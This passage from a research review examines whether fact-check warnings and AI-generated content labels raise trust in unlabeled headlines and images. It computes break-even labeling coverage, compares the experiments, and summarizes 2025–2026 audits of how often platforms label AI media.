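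If we weight the figures in the table by the number of headlines of each kind, people in the warnings-only group would have shared 21.1% of the false headlines and 44.5% of the true ones. Adding "TRUE" labels would have reduced these figures to 17.0% and 43.3%. Sharing of false headlines fell by about four percentage points and sharing of true ones by about one, which seems a good trade. But three-quarters of the true headlines in the experiment had a label. On a real feed, most true stories would be unlabeled, and it was the unlabeled true headlines that people shared less when the labels were added.

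### Break-even coverage

Warnings make people believe some false headlines less and others more, so whether they do good overall depends on how many false headlines get one. Let t be the share of false headlines with a warning, W the fall in belief for those headlines, and U the rise for false headlines without one. The average change in belief in false headlines is then:

U(1 − t) − Wt

This is zero when t = U / (U + W). If a smaller share of false headlines than that gets a warning, belief in false headlines goes up on average.

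The break-even point is 0.0112 / (0.0112 + 0.0324), or about 26%, using the regression estimates from Study 1, and about 21% using the average ratings for false headlines alone. In Study 2, sharing rose by 6.4 percentage points for unlabeled false headlines and fell by 13.7 for those with warnings, so the break-even point is about 32%. Pennycook and colleagues similarly warn that the spread of false headlines and belief in them will increase if fewer than a third get a warning.

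In both experiments, the share of false headlines with a warning was well above these levels. Half the false headlines in Study 1 had a warning, and average belief in false headlines fell from 0.220 to 0.208. In Study 2, three-quarters had one, and average sharing fell from 29.8% to 21.1%. If the Study 2 effects also held when only 5% of false headlines had a warning, sharing would rise to about 35%.

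The calculation depends on U and W staying the same whatever the coverage. Neither experiment tested this by varying coverage, and there is good reason to doubt it. The 36.2% in Study 2 comes from people who had just read that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. To apply that number to a feed where fact-checkers catch 5% of false stories, we have to assume that its users also think 75% of the headlines have been checked.

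In the Bayesian model, a reader who knows that coverage is only 5% barely raises their belief in an unwarned headline. Their average belief in false headlines, including the few that get a warning, falls slightly. Average belief falls at any level of coverage if the reader knows that level, so a Bayesian reader has a break-even point only if they overestimate coverage. A reader who starts at 0.50 and thinks coverage is 75% when it is 5% would end up with an average belief in false headlines of about 0.74. The 26% and 32% figures are therefore best read as rough guides to what could happen when people's estimates of coverage don't track actual coverage.

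The break-even point also depends on whether we count true headlines, which the formula ignores. They gained from the implied truth effect too. If the aim is to widen the gap between true and false headlines, the warnings in Study 1 would do no harm at any coverage, because true headlines gained at least as much as unlabeled false ones. In Study 2, unlabeled false headlines gained more, so the break-even point would be about 14%.

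It would also be better to measure coverage by views than by headlines. Fact-checkers who concentrate on popular stories might cover a small share of false headlines but a much larger share of what people see. Delays reduce the share of views that carry a warning. According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook took more than three days to add its "Disputed" warning after fact-checkers had disputed a story. If half of all false stories eventually get a warning, but half of their views come before it appears, only 25% of views carry a warning.

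### Tests that found no effect

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment, run in May 2017, that found no measurable change in belief in unlabeled headlines, true or false. The 2,994 participants also came from Mechanical Turk. Most saw three true headlines and six false ones, and in the groups with warnings, four of the six false headlines had a warning. It read either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact", depending on the group.

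The results are easier to compare with Study 1 if we put both on the original four-point scale:

| | Pennycook and colleagues, Study 1 | Clayton and colleagues, "Disputed" | Clayton and colleagues, "Rated false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a warning | 6 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Fall in belief for those headlines | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Rise in belief for unlabeled false headlines | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

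The estimates in the bottom row are nearly identical, but only Study 1 was large enough to distinguish an effect of 0.03 from zero. About 2,600 people in Study 1 rated 18 unlabeled headlines each. The estimate of 0.02 for "Disputed" comes from about 400 people who rated at most two unlabeled false headlines each. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.11, which is consistent with no effect or with one three times the size of Study 1's. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the precision to detect an effect as small as the one in Study 1, although they report in their abstract only that the warnings didn't affect unlabeled headlines.

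The experiments differ more in the effect of the warnings themselves, which was two or three times as large for Clayton and colleagues. Their warnings named the fact-checkers, which may have helped. Clayton and colleagues also suggest that participants were on their guard because they had rated a series of political statements as true or false earlier in the survey. Taking their estimates at face value, warnings would reduce belief in false headlines overall once about 8% of them were labeled "Disputed", or about 11% were labeled "Rated false". If the true rise in belief for unlabeled headlines were at the top of the confidence interval for "Disputed", that threshold would be about 31%. So the experiment doesn't refute the implied truth effect, but it suggests that effective warnings could be worth having at much lower coverage than Study 1 implies.

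A later test used comments from ordinary users instead of official warnings. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about Covid-19, six of them false. In two of the three groups, four of the false posts each had a comment debunking them. In one of those groups, the comments linked to a fact-check. Belief in the two uncorrected false posts rose by 0.04 on a four-point scale when the comments had no link, and fell by 0.06 when they did. Neither change was statistically significant, nor were the changes for true posts.

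This is weak evidence against the effect. The corrections lowered belief in the posts they were attached to only slightly, by between 0.01 and 0.16 depending on the country and the link. If the implied truth effect is about a third of the warning effect, as Pennycook and colleagues found, it would have been very hard to detect here. Also, a correction from a stranger gives readers no reason to think that somebody is checking every post. If the implied truth effect depends on readers inferring that unlabeled posts have been checked, we should therefore expect little or no effect in this experiment.

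Labels might also affect how people see a whole site. In *The Ineffectiveness of Fact-Checking Labels on News Memes and Articles*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Schmierbach and colleagues (2020) tested "confirmed" and "disputed" labels on memes with 312 people and on news articles with 452. The labels didn't seem to help people judge the credibility of individual posts, but people rated the site's overall quality higher when labels were present. This reassurance is more general than the implied truth effect, because someone could think better of the site without considering what a missing label means for any particular post.

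### How well warnings work

The evidence that warnings reduce belief in the items that carry them is much stronger. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, who saw either no warnings or warnings on a high proportion of false posts. Ten experiments measured belief and 11 measured sharing. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so they look larger than the rating-scale changes given above. In relative terms, the warnings in Study 1 reduced belief by about 15%, and those in Study 2 reduced sharing by about 46%.

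Warnings reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, though the effects were smaller than for other people. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) lists several possible explanations, including that these people trust fact-checkers' verdicts but not their choice of what to check. If so, they would have reason to take a warning seriously but infer very little from its absence, especially on stories that favor the side they think fact-checkers protect. They might then be less prone to the implied truth effect than people who trust fact-checkers completely. In Study 1, the effect didn't differ between Trump and Clinton supporters, but this is only weak evidence because political preference is a poor stand-in for trust.

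An earlier review, Martel and Rand's *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), also concludes that warnings generally work, but that their effects depend on how platforms design them and what they put them on, so it is hard to choose a single value of W for the break-even formula. *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023) notes that few studies have followed people over time, and that those that did generally found that the effect of a warning decays. The experiments on unlabeled headlines above measured responses in a single session, so they don't show whether the implied truth effect fades at the same rate. If it lasted longer than the warning effect, the break-even point would rise with time.

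### Evidence from real platforms

Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested labels in people's actual social media feeds and search results, rather than in a survey, where people know they are being asked about each headline. The labels rated the credibility of news sources, not individual stories. After three weeks, the researchers couldn't detect any average change in how much news people got from low-quality sources. They could also rule out even small average effects on belief in popular misinformation about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. If labels have this little effect in ordinary use, perhaps because people scroll past them, they may not have much effect on how people judge unlabeled stories either.

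The best-known warnings on platforms now come from users. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short corrections called Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under a post only if enough raters with different political views find it helpful, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checks in the United States with a similar system (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*).

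Community Notes seem to work on the posts that have them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that, in Twitter's own survey, a helpful note made people about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026) describes research that found notes made people more likely to retract their misleading posts. The evidence on spread is mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one study in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and a more recent analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both findings could be right if notes slow the spread of a post but usually appear after most people have seen it.

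These results don't show how notes affect the posts without them. The implied truth effect could be weaker than with professional warnings, because readers who know that volunteers write the notes may not expect them to cover everything. It could also be stronger, because the need for agreement across political lines creates another way for a misleading post to stay unlabeled. Somebody may have written an accurate note that raters on one side wouldn't endorse, and other readers can't distinguish that post from one that nobody questioned. Since late 2025, X has also let AI accounts write notes, which go through the same ratings. These accounts might increase the number of notes, but they could also lead readers to assume that software is checking every post.

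The implied truth effect could make notes look more effective than they are. Some field studies estimate the benefit of notes by comparing posts that have one with similar posts that don't. If notes on some posts help posts without notes spread, the gap between the two groups widens, and the researchers would mistake the extra spread for a benefit of the notes. To avoid this, they would need a comparison group of people who see no notes, like the control groups in the headline experiments.

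## Experiments with labels on AI-generated images and text

Unlike a fact-check warning, which marks a story as false, an AI label only shows how someone made a picture or text. Since 2023, several experiments have tested whether AI labels also change how people judge the items around them. The main worry is that people will come to trust unlabeled AI pictures. So far there is better evidence that the labels make people trust real photographs a little more and believe false claims more often when real photographs accompany them.

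### Real photographs and unlabeled fakes

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran their Instagram experiment with the Tyson picture in April 2025 with 877 people. One group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the AI pictures. Another saw three AI pictures labeled "Misleading", with a note that the post contained AI media and might mislead. A control group saw no labels. The researchers rescaled people's answers about whether each event had really happened to run from 0 to 1.

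Both labels lowered ratings of the pictures that carried them by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between the label that mentioned only AI and the one that also warned that the post might mislead. Ratings of unlabeled pictures rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This rise was about a fifth the size of the drop for labeled pictures, compared with about a third for warnings on headlines.

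The figure of 0.019 may be slightly too low. The regression formula counts everyone in the two label groups as exposed to labels, but the posts came in random order, so on average a quarter of the unlabeled posts appeared before the first label. If those posts couldn't show the effect, the rise on the rest was nearer 0.025. (Elsewhere the paper describes counting only posts that came after the first label, in which case no correction is needed.)

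The rise was 0.024 and statistically significant for real photographs, but 0.011 and not significant for unlabeled AI pictures. So the experiment neither establishes nor rules out the harmful case, in which people trust a fake more because other fakes carry labels. The difference between 0.024 and 0.011 could easily be chance, and Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to settle the question. Someone who draws a conclusion from a missing label has the same reason to apply it to an unlabeled fake as to a real photograph.

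If labels raise trust in unlabeled images mostly when those images are real photographs, the effect may be a benefit, because many readers already doubt genuine pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a wire-service photograph or a matching AI image. Many readers thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who thought an image was AI were less interested in the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower, by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was authentic.

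Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that even a rise in trust that is small relative to the direct effect could do harm, because platforms will miss a lot of AI content and the rise would be spread over all of it. But this argument requires a rise for unlabeled AI pictures, and that rise could be zero. If the 0.011 estimate is correct, the break-even formula from the headline experiments suggests that labels reduce belief in AI pictures overall once they cover about 11% of them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found platform-applied labels on 33% of deepfakes, which is well above that threshold. As with headlines, the calculation assumes that the effects stay the same whatever the coverage.

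*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports by far the largest test, with two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI images were labeled, people rated unlabeled content as more authentic. The implied authenticity effect is fairly unlikely to be a fluke, since there were more than twelve times as many participants as in the German experiment. However, the increase was for unlabeled content in general, so it is unclear how much of it went to fakes.

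### Reassurance and suspicion

A label on one picture can affect how someone judges the next, unlabeled picture in two opposite ways. It can reassure them, as in the Tyson example, because somebody seems to be labeling the fakes. It can also alert the same person that the feed contains AI pictures, which makes them suspect that the next picture is one too.

*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) first reports an experiment on political images. AI labels made people think humans had less of a part in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it. The labels didn't change how true people thought the images were, or whether they said they would engage with them. A follow-up tested whether seeing labeled AI images made people more likely to think that later, unlabeled AI images were human-made. The total effect was close to zero. The paper attributes this to two effects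 that cancelled out, because reassurance raised trust while a general skepticism caused by the earlier labels lowered it.

The cancellation is plausible, but it is much harder to show than the total effect. Let R be the reassurance, S the amount by which labels raise skepticism, and K the amount by which each unit of skepticism lowers the rating of an unlabeled picture. Then:

Total effect = R − S × K

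If researchers decide at random who sees labels, they can directly measure the total effect on ratings of unlabeled pictures and S, the effect of labels on skepticism. They can't measure K, the effect of skepticism on those ratings, in the same way unless they also control how skeptical people are. Instead, they usually measure skepticism and see how strongly it goes with lower ratings. Suppose labels raise skepticism by 0.2, and people who are one unit more skeptical rate unlabeled pictures 0.1 lower. The effect through skepticism is then −0.02, so if the total effect is zero, the effect through reassurance must be +0.02.

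But some people are naturally skeptical and would call most pictures fake with or without labels. Skepticism would then be linked to low ratings even if making someone more skeptical had no effect on their ratings. The true K and the true R would both be zero, but the calculation would still find two paths of equal size. When the total is close to zero, any error in estimating one path produces an equal and opposite error in the other, so two offsetting paths are weaker evidence than they seem.

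An experiment could better separate suspicion from the reassurance of a missing label by changing where the unlabeled pictures appear. After people have seen labels in one feed, half of them could see the unlabeled pictures in the same feed and half on another site that doesn't label anything. People should still be suspicious on the second site, but they would have no reason to find a missing label there reassuring.

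Experiments with text give little sign that AI labels make people suspicious in general. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an AI icon and a line saying ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and reduced people's interest in the policy. It didn't make them more concerned about misinformation in online news.

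This is only indirect evidence against the suspicion path, because someone can doubt the next picture in a feed without becoming more worried about online news as a whole. Participants also saw only one label. Another result fits the idea that labels alert people to AI. Some participants first read a short text explaining that generative AI can produce realistic writing and images. Wang and colleagues expected this text to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Perhaps AI labels work partly by reminding people that AI content exists, and the text had already reminded these participants.

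### From "not AI" to "true"

AI labels can mislead people even if every AI image has one. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Everyone saw 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI image or a human-made photograph. One of the false claims with a real photograph was that someone had seen an unknown species at Chernobyl. For each post, people answered whether they believed the claim.

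The control group saw no labels. In the second group, all twelve AI images carried the label "AI-Generated" and no photographs did. In the third group, four of the twelve AI images lacked the label and four of the twelve photographs wrongly had it. People in the second and third groups read beforehand that the platform used a system to label images that AI might have made.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues compared the control group with the other two combined. They report that people correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. We can work out the approximate size of the other changes from their regression, for a typical participant and post:

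| Post | Change in correct answers when the feed had labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | up about 3 percentage points |
| False claim, human-made photograph | down about 3 points |
| True claim, AI image | down about 5 points |
| True claim, human-made photograph | up less than 1 point (not significant) |

Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but they also made people believe more of the false claims with photographs, and the two effects were about the same size. Labels also made people doubt true claims that came with AI images. People treated the label as a clue to whether a claim was true, even though in this experiment half the claims with AI images were true and so were half of those with photographs.

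As a result, people became slightly worse at the task overall. The researchers measured this with sensitivity, written d′, which is how well someone tells true claims from false ones regardless of which answer they lean toward:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Sensitivity measures how well a person tells true claims from false ones. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims the person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who guesses at random scores zero. Average sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels. For a person with no bias toward accepting or rejecting claims, accuracy would fall from about 59% to about 58%. The difference is tiny and only just significant (p = 0.046), so it is safer to conclude that the labels didn't help than that they did harm overall.

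The results for photographs show the property gap from the flood example. They can't all be due to gaps in the labeling of AI images, because the second group's labels had no gaps, and that group still did no better on false claims with photographs than people who saw faulty labels, and if anything did slightly worse.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may mistakenly think the label marks false claims, and so trust claims without it. Or the labels may draw people's attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as photographs taken out of context. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In the second group, 67.3% of people had the impression that some AI images had gone unlabeled, although none had. The question itself may have prompted this impression. Still, the result suggests that a missing label can influence people even if they don't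 believe the platform labels every AI image.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the fakes that labels miss. The paper concludes that people in a feed with labels are more likely to fall for misinformation with an unlabeled AI image. Its evidence is that the group with faulty labels did worse on false claims with AI images than the group with complete labels. That would happen even if a missing label had no effect, because a third of these posts had lost a helpful warning. To find an implied authenticity effect, the researchers would need to compare the unlabeled AI images in the third group with the same images in the control group. Rijsbosch and colleagues list this paper and the one by Pawelczyk and colleagues among those noting, for example, that labels can increase belief in unlabeled misleading AI content, but neither paper demonstrates this.

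The fall in belief for true claims with AI images also calls for some caution. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough real posts that paired true claims with AI images, so they took false posts with AI images and rewrote the captions to make them true. One post is about whether Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. People may have seen no good reason for a genuine news item to use an AI image, and news organizations seldom use realistic ones. If such images become normal in news, the label may stop making people doubt the claim.

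*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labels lowered people's belief in political posts, and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. The Debrief's report on AI-generated content describes a study of social media posts about science in which an AI label reduced trust in correct information and could make misinformation more credible. The gain in credibility is odd, since labels on AI images generally make false claims less believable. It suggests that people interpret "AI-generated" differently depending on the subject, and that some may take it as a sign of objectivity.

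Wittenberg and colleagues also found signs of this confusion when they tested several labels on misleading AI images with 7,579 Americans. They asked people how much each label had helped them understand whether the content was true or false. On average, people rated every label at least somewhat helpful, including the one that mentioned only AI. In the second of the two experiments, they rated the "AI-generated" label more helpful for judging truth than a label warning that the image could mislead. All the images were misleading, so inferring from the AI label that an image was false led people to the right answer in this case.

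These experiments couldn't test how labels affect unlabeled posts. Each person saw a single post, with or without a label, so nobody saw an unlabeled post after a labeled one. Wittenberg and colleagues chose this design to limit how much deceptive material people saw. They measured only the warning effect. In the first experiment, the plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations.

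Researchers can also find it hard to separate a picture's origin from its truth. One of the six AI pictures in the German experiment shows the climate activist Greta Thunberg with a protest sign that has altered wording. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have changed the wording with ordinary photo editing. If so, "Misleading" was an accurate label for that picture but "AI-generated" was not.

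### Headlines and other text

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found no sign that labeling some headlines changes how people respond to unlabeled ones. In their first study, in 2023, 1,976 Americans rated 16 headlines, eight of which ChatGPT had written from real or fabricated news articles. In one group, all eight carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence", and in another, only four did. Half the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the others rated how likely they would be to share them. The labels did not significantly change the ratings of unlabeled headlines, whether or not ChatGPT had written them.

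The second study, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, gives a more precise estimate. Ratings of unlabeled headlines were 0.04 higher on a six-point scale when other headlines had labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rise is 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.022. This interval includes zero, but the result is also consistent with the 0.019 from the German experiment and the 0.011 from the first experiment on fact-check warnings, which both fall within it.

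It is also a poor test of partial labeling, because every AI headline in the label groups had a label. Before the second study began, all participants, including the control group, read that any AI headlines would be labeled. The control group then saw no labels, so they had good reason to conclude that people had written all ten headlines. The study therefore compared unlabeled headlines in two groups that had the same reason to believe people wrote them.

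There is good reason to expect a weaker effect on unlabeled headlines than on unlabeled pictures, because the labels also had a smaller direct effect on headlines. In the two studies, they lowered ratings of labeled headlines by 0.17 and 0.11 points. That is roughly 0.03 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the German pictures. If the effect on unlabeled headlines is about a fifth of the direct effect, as it was for the pictures, it would be well under 0.01, too small for either study to have detected.

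People may also already assume that a person wrote an unlabeled headline. Altay and Gilardi infer this from an earlier experiment that labeled human headlines as human-written. The gap between AI-labeled and human-labeled headlines in that experiment was about the same as the gap between AI-labeled and unlabeled headlines in theirs. If they are right, a missing label gives readers no new information. Pictures are different because many readers suspect that even a real news photograph is synthetic.

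The effect of a label also depends on what people think it means. Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. Among these participants, the label had no detectable effect on ratings of the headlines that carried it. It lowered ratings only when people were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they got no explanation and apparently assumed the same. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that political messages were about equally persuasive whether people saw an AI label, a human label or none. If a label doesn't make people doubt the text that carries it, they have little reason to trust unlabeled text more.

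### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | AI items with a label | What people judged | Effect on unlabeled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 3 of 6 pictures | Whether the event happened | Real photographs up 0.024, AI pictures up 0.011 (not significant) |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Some images | Authenticity | Up |
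| *It Works When It Works*, follow-up | Images seen earlier | Whether a human made the image | Close to zero for AI images |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 12 of 12, or 8 of 12 images | Whether the claim is true | People believed more false claims with photographs |
| Altay and Gilardi, first study | 8 of 8, or 4 of 8 headlines | Accuracy or sharing | None detected |
| Altay and Gilardi, second study | All headlines | Accuracy and sharing | Up 0.008 (not significant) |

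The share of AI items with a label doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Two of the experiments varied that share, and the change had no detectable effect on how people judged unlabeled human-made items. But they only compared labeling all the AI items with labeling half or two-thirds of them, so we don't know what happens when labels are rare.

The difference in the questions people answered doesn't explain the difference in results either. *It Works When It Works* asked how pictures were made and found that a missing label had almost no effect, while Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked whether claims were true and found an effect. We might expect the stronger effect in the first study, because an AI label is about how a picture was made.

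The kind of picture is a better explanation. The follow-up in *It Works When It Works* measured trust only in unlabeled AI images and found almost no effect, which is close to the small, uncertain rise for AI pictures in Germany. The clearer effects in the other experiments were for real photographs. Perhaps AI images contain oddities that make people doubt them whatever the labels suggest. In the Tyson picture, for instance, his face tattoo has the wrong shape and the flag hangs strangely.

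Höltervennhoff and colleagues found almost no change in belief in true claims with photographs, which doesn't fit this explanation well. If missing labels make people trust photographs, belief should have risen for true claims with photographs as well as for false ones. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of about two percentage points, so the misfit could be chance. Chance could also explain much of the variation in the table, because a real effect of 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 would show up in some experiments of this size and not in others.

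The experiments also differed in what the control group knew, which matters if reassurance and suspicion have opposite effects. People can learn from labels both that a feed contains AI content and that somebody is marking it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that shows why the first of these matters. People read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and trusted those attributed to AI less only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

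Höltervennhoff and colleagues told their control group that posts might contain AI images, so everyone was on guard from the start and the labels mostly reassured people about the unlabeled posts. This may be why they found an effect, and why the labels didn't make people generally more inclined to answer "false". In the second study by Altay and Gilardi, the control group knew both that there might be AI headlines and that these would be labeled, so the labels themselves added no information about the unlabeled ones. If the participants in *It Works When It Works* had no such warning, the labels could have both put them on guard and reassured them about unlabeled items, and these effects might well have canceled out.

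This account was devised to fit existing results, so it needs its own test. Researchers could warn half of the control group and half of the label group beforehand that the feed mixes AI pictures with real ones. If suspicion is offsetting the labels' reassuring effect, labels should raise trust in unlabeled pictures more among people who got the warning. The experiment should have enough participants to measure the rise separately for real photographs and fakes.

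## How much AI-generated content is labeled in practice

In the experiments, the researchers usually labeled at least half of the AI pictures. Real platforms often label a smaller share. Most audits from 2025 and 2026 found labels on between one in six and three in five AI posts. Rates were generally higher when the auditors uploaded the posts themselves than when they looked for misleading ones already in circulation.

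### How a post gets its label

The simplest way to label AI content is to ask uploaders to declare it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in August 2026 that TikTok and YouTube require this for realistic AI content, while X makes it optional. On December 2, 2026, Meta extended its own requirement from realistic video and audio to realistic images. Meta will also limit the reach of undisclosed AI content that it detects and stop recommending accounts that keep posting it, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. These penalties give honest uploaders another reason to declare AI content, but they also give people who want to deceive a reason to remove the signals Meta looks for.

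Signed metadata, such as a C2PA record, doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty as long as the file stays intact. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and an ordinary download can too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes right-clicking on a video from OpenAI's Sora app and saving a copy without the record. Platforms also remove records. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a Sora video with a valid record to eight platforms, and none kept the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

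A platform can miss an intact record if it reads a different format. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains how this happened in March 2026. Meta AI wrote an ordinary metadata tag, while Google and OpenAI put the same information inside a C2PA record, each using a different version of the standard. Instagram apparently read the ordinary tag but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest looked for both but couldn't interpret Google's version of C2PA. A Meta AI picture could therefore appear on LinkedIn without a label even though the tool had marked it and nobody had tampered with it.

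Invisible watermarks are harder to lose than metadata because they are in the picture itself. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own AI posts from the platforms, most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still find their signals. In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies for the article *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven companies didn't seem to have one, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognized all the test images from its own AI.

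Software can also look for traces of AI in the picture or video when the file carries no mark. YouTube began labeling videos this way in May 2026, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. Creators who think the software made a mistake can change the disclosure themselves, which protects them from false accusations but also lets someone willing to lie remove a correct label. They can't change it if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that AI generated all of it.

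### Tests with known AI files

The cleanest way to measure how much AI-generated content gets labeled is to make AI images and videos, post them without disclosing that they are AI-generated, and count the labels. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, did this with 516 posts in its first audit, in October 2025. Its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 files with ten AI tools and checked for labels 24 hours after posting them.

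| Audit | Date | Platforms | AI posts with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, first audit | October 2025 | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 of 516 (33%) |
| Indicator, second audit | March 2026 | The same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 of 59 (61%) |

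The 61% labeling rate is close to a best case, because 15 of the 17 files carried signals that free tools could detect, and nobody had tried to remove them. Instagram labeled 14 of the 17 files, TikTok 10, X 7, and YouTube 5 of 8. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, and YouTube missed a video from Grok, the AI model on X.

Coverage can also change quickly. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 AI images in March, but in September it labeled every test file from Google, Meta and OpenAI, probably because it had started reading C2PA records. Someone who learned in the spring that a missing label on Instagram meant very little would have had outdated information by the fall, and nothing on an unlabeled post would have shown that labeling had changed.

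### Posts already in circulation

Upload tests show whether platforms can read a mark, but people who spread fakes may remove the marks or use tools that don't add any. In other audits, researchers therefore collect posts that people are already seeing and have experts judge which are AI-generated.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the research group AI Forensics, found that 58% of the AI content in its first TikTok sample and 41% in its second had no label. On Instagram, 3 of 13 AI posts had a label. Creators had applied all but one of the labels. By August 2026, creators had added only about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues.

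Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) found that only 16.5% of the misinformation with AI-made pictures or video had a visible label from the platform or the creator. Fact-checkers reviewed posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, covering health, migration, climate change, national politics and the war in Ukraine. One unlabeled YouTube video with 61,700 views showed a "Dr. Isabela Navarro", who doesn't exist, claiming that honey raises testosterone.

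Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero elsewhere. These are probably each platform's contribution to the overall rate of 16.5%, since they add up to roughly that total. The report describes them as the labeling rate on each platform, but that can't be right because the overall rate is higher than all of them. Judging by the report's other numbers, about 60% of the AI-made misinformation was on TikTok, which would put the platform's own labeling rate at nearly 25%. The same calculation gives about 5% for YouTube.

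Videos were sampled in proportion to their views, so one with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000. This makes the 16.5% close to the share of views that went to labeled posts, which is more useful than a simple count of posts. It could still overstate that share if some labels were added after most people had watched.

The 33% figure for deepfakes comes from the main audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, at the end of August 2026. They searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and three of them examined a random sample of 400 posts from the results. They counted a post as a deepfake if it was synthetic, looked like a genuine recording of something that could exist, and might fool a viewer with little digital experience. They found 43 deepfakes, 14 of which had a label from the platform's own labeling system.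 With so few deepfakes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 47%.

The real labeling rate might be lower, because the researchers called a post synthetic only when they saw clear signs of it. They may have missed the most convincing fakes, which platforms could also be missing. Some labels are also easy to overlook. Across all the posts they collected, 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description.

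The platforms' own statistics don't show what share of AI-generated content is labeled. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that in 29 days of October 2024, Instagram displayed its "AI info" label more than a trillion times, on over 330 million pieces of content. But Meta doesn't give the total amount of AI content on Instagram.

### Real photographs with AI labels

Platforms could label more fakes by relying more on detection software, but they would also mislabel more real photographs. NewsGuard ran 15 authentic news photographs from the war between the United States and Iran through five commercial detectors in April and May 2026. The detectors classified the photographs as AI-generated 13% of the time, and the worst detector misclassified 40% of them.

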